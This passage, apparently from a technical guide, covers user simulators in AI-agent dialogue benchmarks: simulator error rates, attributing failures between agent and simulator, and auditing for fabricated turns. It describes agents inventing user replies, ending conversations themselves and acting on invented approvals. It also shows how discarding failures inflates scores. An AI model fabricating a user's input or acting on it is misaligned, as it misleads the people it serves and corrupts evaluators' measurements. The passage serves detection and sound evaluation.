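Simulators have their own faults, and some look like fabricated turns. A simulator may start speaking as the assistant, reveal information the agent was supposed to ask for, or end the conversation before the agent can act.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) deliberately provoked the role confusion. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. If the simulator then gave an answer, it had slipped into the assistant's role. GPT-4o did so in 61% of 2,000 cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b, a model trained on real users' messages. These rates come from a stress test, so they are weak evidence of how often simulators switch roles in ordinary conversations.

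Several benchmarks report how often their simulators make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) used two annotators with customer-service expertise, and Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. An error is *critical* if it can prevent success or, in Yano and colleagues' definition, affect the result.

| Test | Simulator | Conversations with any error | Conversations with a critical error |
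|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, airline | GPT-4.1 | 47% | 13% |
| Barres and colleagues, retail | GPT-4.1 | 40% | 12% |
| Barres and colleagues, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 16% | 6% |
| *τ-Knowledge* | a language model | not given | 2% (4 of 194) |
| Yano and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 54–63% | 18–24% |
| Yano and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | 66–78% | 34–50% |
| Yano and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 70–84% | 42–52% |

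The error rates vary too widely for any one of them to serve as a general rate. Yano and colleagues' simulators had to follow instructions in Japanese, and the researchers included unnatural Japanese in their list of errors. Barres and colleagues attribute their low telecom error rate to the phone and its tools, which limit what the user can do.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps on a user's behalf, reviewers found 4 wrong replies among 312, or 1.3%. If errors were independent and each conversation contained five replies, about 6% of conversations would include at least one wrong reply.

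Errors that withhold something from the agent appear to be common. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark of agents that search hospital records, 41.8% of the simulator errors that forced a rerun were omitted conditions and 19.5% were early endings. Leaked knowledge was part of a residual category that made up 7.7%. Most of the simulator failures in Yano and colleagues' test were also early endings. For one agent, giving the simulator guidelines in English instead of Japanese cut the retail failures attributed to the simulator from 36 to 12.

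### Attributing a failure to the right side

It is often impossible to tell from the transcript alone who was at fault, because different processes can produce the same words. Suppose the user's goal is to travel on 14 March.

| What the transcript shows | Process responsible | Side at fault | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for 15 March | policy | agent | count as a failure |
| The user asks for 15 March | simulator | simulator | discard and rerun |
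| The user asks for 15 March, but the simulator sent "14 March" | harness | harness | fix it and rerun the whole test |
| The conversation ends before the booking | simulator sent the stop signal | simulator | discard and rerun |
| The conversation ends before the booking | policy wrote the stop signal | agent | count as a failure |

Yano and colleagues ask a language model to attribute each failed trial to the agent, the simulator or the evaluation framework. The model receives the user's instructions, the scoring criteria, the agent's policy document and the transcript. This is a reasonable way to sort hundreds of failures, but a fabricated turn could lead to a wrong attribution. If the harness had stored the invented "15 March" as a user message, the transcript would show the user contradicting the instructions, and the model would attribute the failure to the simulator. A rule that discards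 simulator errors would then exclude the agent's failure from the score.

Discarding failures attributed to the simulator introduces another bias, because a simulator can also help an agent by revealing too much, and those successes still count. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 279 of Yano and colleagues' 342 retail trials succeeded, and the model attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the simulator. Removing those 36 would raise the success rate from 81.6% to 91.2%. The bias could be substantial. In a separate comparison, GLM-5.2's simulated users made critical errors in 23.9% of conversations with that agent, while only about 10% of the agent's trials in the main test failed for any reason. Many critical errors therefore probably occurred in dialogues that counted as successes.

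*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) makes a similar adjustment. Removing failures caused by the user or the environment raised the success rate with human users from 61% to 75%. The adjusted figure helps with diagnosis, but a fair estimate would apply the same validity check to successes.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports an agent-error rate of 48.9% with simulated users and 24.5% with real users. According to the paper, the rate is lower with real users because they are more often ambiguous or only partly compliant, so more of the errors in their conversations come from the user.

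Barres and colleagues separate the causes of failure by also testing the agent without a user, giving it a written description of the problem and control of all the tools, including the user's. GPT-4.1's telecom success rate was 18 points lower when it had to work through a user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. If an agent also fails without a user, it probably cannot solve the task, whatever the simulator did.

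Some simulator faults produce no visible error. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) examine simulators trained to act out a label that describes how a past conversation ended, such as "frustrated". The label partly reflects what the old agent did in that conversation. In their example, one recommendation succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, and the old agent made each equally often. A new agent that always makes the better recommendation should succeed 80% of the time, but in simulation it still succeeds 50% of the time. They recommend using labels that describe traits the user has before the conversation, such as low patience, so that frustration depends on what the new agent does.

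Checking simulated messages before the agent receives them prevents some errors. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to check that each simulated user message fits the scenario and to request a new one if it doesn't, up to three times. Judging the agent is a separate step, and the scores never reach the simulator or the monitor. This separation keeps the simulator's errors apart from the agent's. But the monitor checks only the simulator's messages, so it would miss a user reply that the agent invents.

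### Auditing a dialogue test

An audit starts with the log, where Deng and colleagues' protocol stores the user's public messages separately from the simulator's private state and the reason the conversation stopped. The agent receives only the public conversation and the resources it is allowed to use. The simulator also has the user's facts and persona, but not the hidden answers or the judge's feedback. A separate auditor compares the simulator's messages with those facts, looks for leaked answers, and checks that the recorded reason for stopping matches the dialogue. Across five subject areas, 95.7% of conversations passed on average.

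That auditor examines the simulator, so a developer looking for fabricated turns should add fields to every message that record which process generated it and why generation stopped. A provenance record already contains the generating process. The developer should also log the agent's raw tokens, since a parser may remove a user marker before anyone reads the message.

The next step is to count the fabricated turns and the dialogues that contain them. If 30 of the 200 dialogues contain one fabricated turn each, and every dialogue has eight agent turns, the rate is 30 in 1,600, or about 19 per thousand agent turns. That affects 15% of dialogues, and a report should give both numbers because one invented reply can spoil a whole dialogue. The true rate may be above zero even if the count is zero. With no cases in *n* independent turns, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3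 / *n*, or 1.9 per thousand for 1,600 turns. Turns in the same dialogue are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The developer should then repeat the test without the extra stop sequences but with the model's normal end-of-turn tokens. Any increase in fabricated turns shows how many the harness had been hiding. This run should use a copy of the database and tools that have no effects outside the test, because an agent that invents an approval may act on it.

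Changing the simulator tests whether the score depends on one simulated user. In Naous and colleagues' coding and mathematics tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. *AppWorld-UL* found much less variation, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two success measures. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with a simulator trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing ones. Their study with people showed the same pattern, so they propose cross-simulator testing as a cheap substitute for human trials.

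A new simulator may not expose an agent that ignores the user's replies altogether. Changing the user's hidden goal is a more direct test. The developer can run the York booking again with the same opening message but move the goal from 14 to 21 March. An agent that waits for the answer should change its booking. An agent that invents the date has no access to the new goal, so its choices should follow the same distribution as before:

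$$P(\text{date booked} \mid \text{goal} = 14) = P(\text{date booked} \mid \text{goal} = 21)$$

This test needs no labels, so it can also detect inventions in ordinary prose. It requires repeated runs, because an agent may book different dates by chance, and it works only if the opening message does not reveal the goal.

People should still check every dialogue the software flags, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of the others, to find what it missed. If they read 50 of the 170 unflagged dialogues and find one fabricated turn, the best estimate is three or four among all 170, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 18. It helps if they record their own verdicts before seeing a model's. In *CUEing User Simulators*, a researcher changed only one of 100 failure labels a language model had assigned, but people who start from a plausible label may be inclined to keep it.
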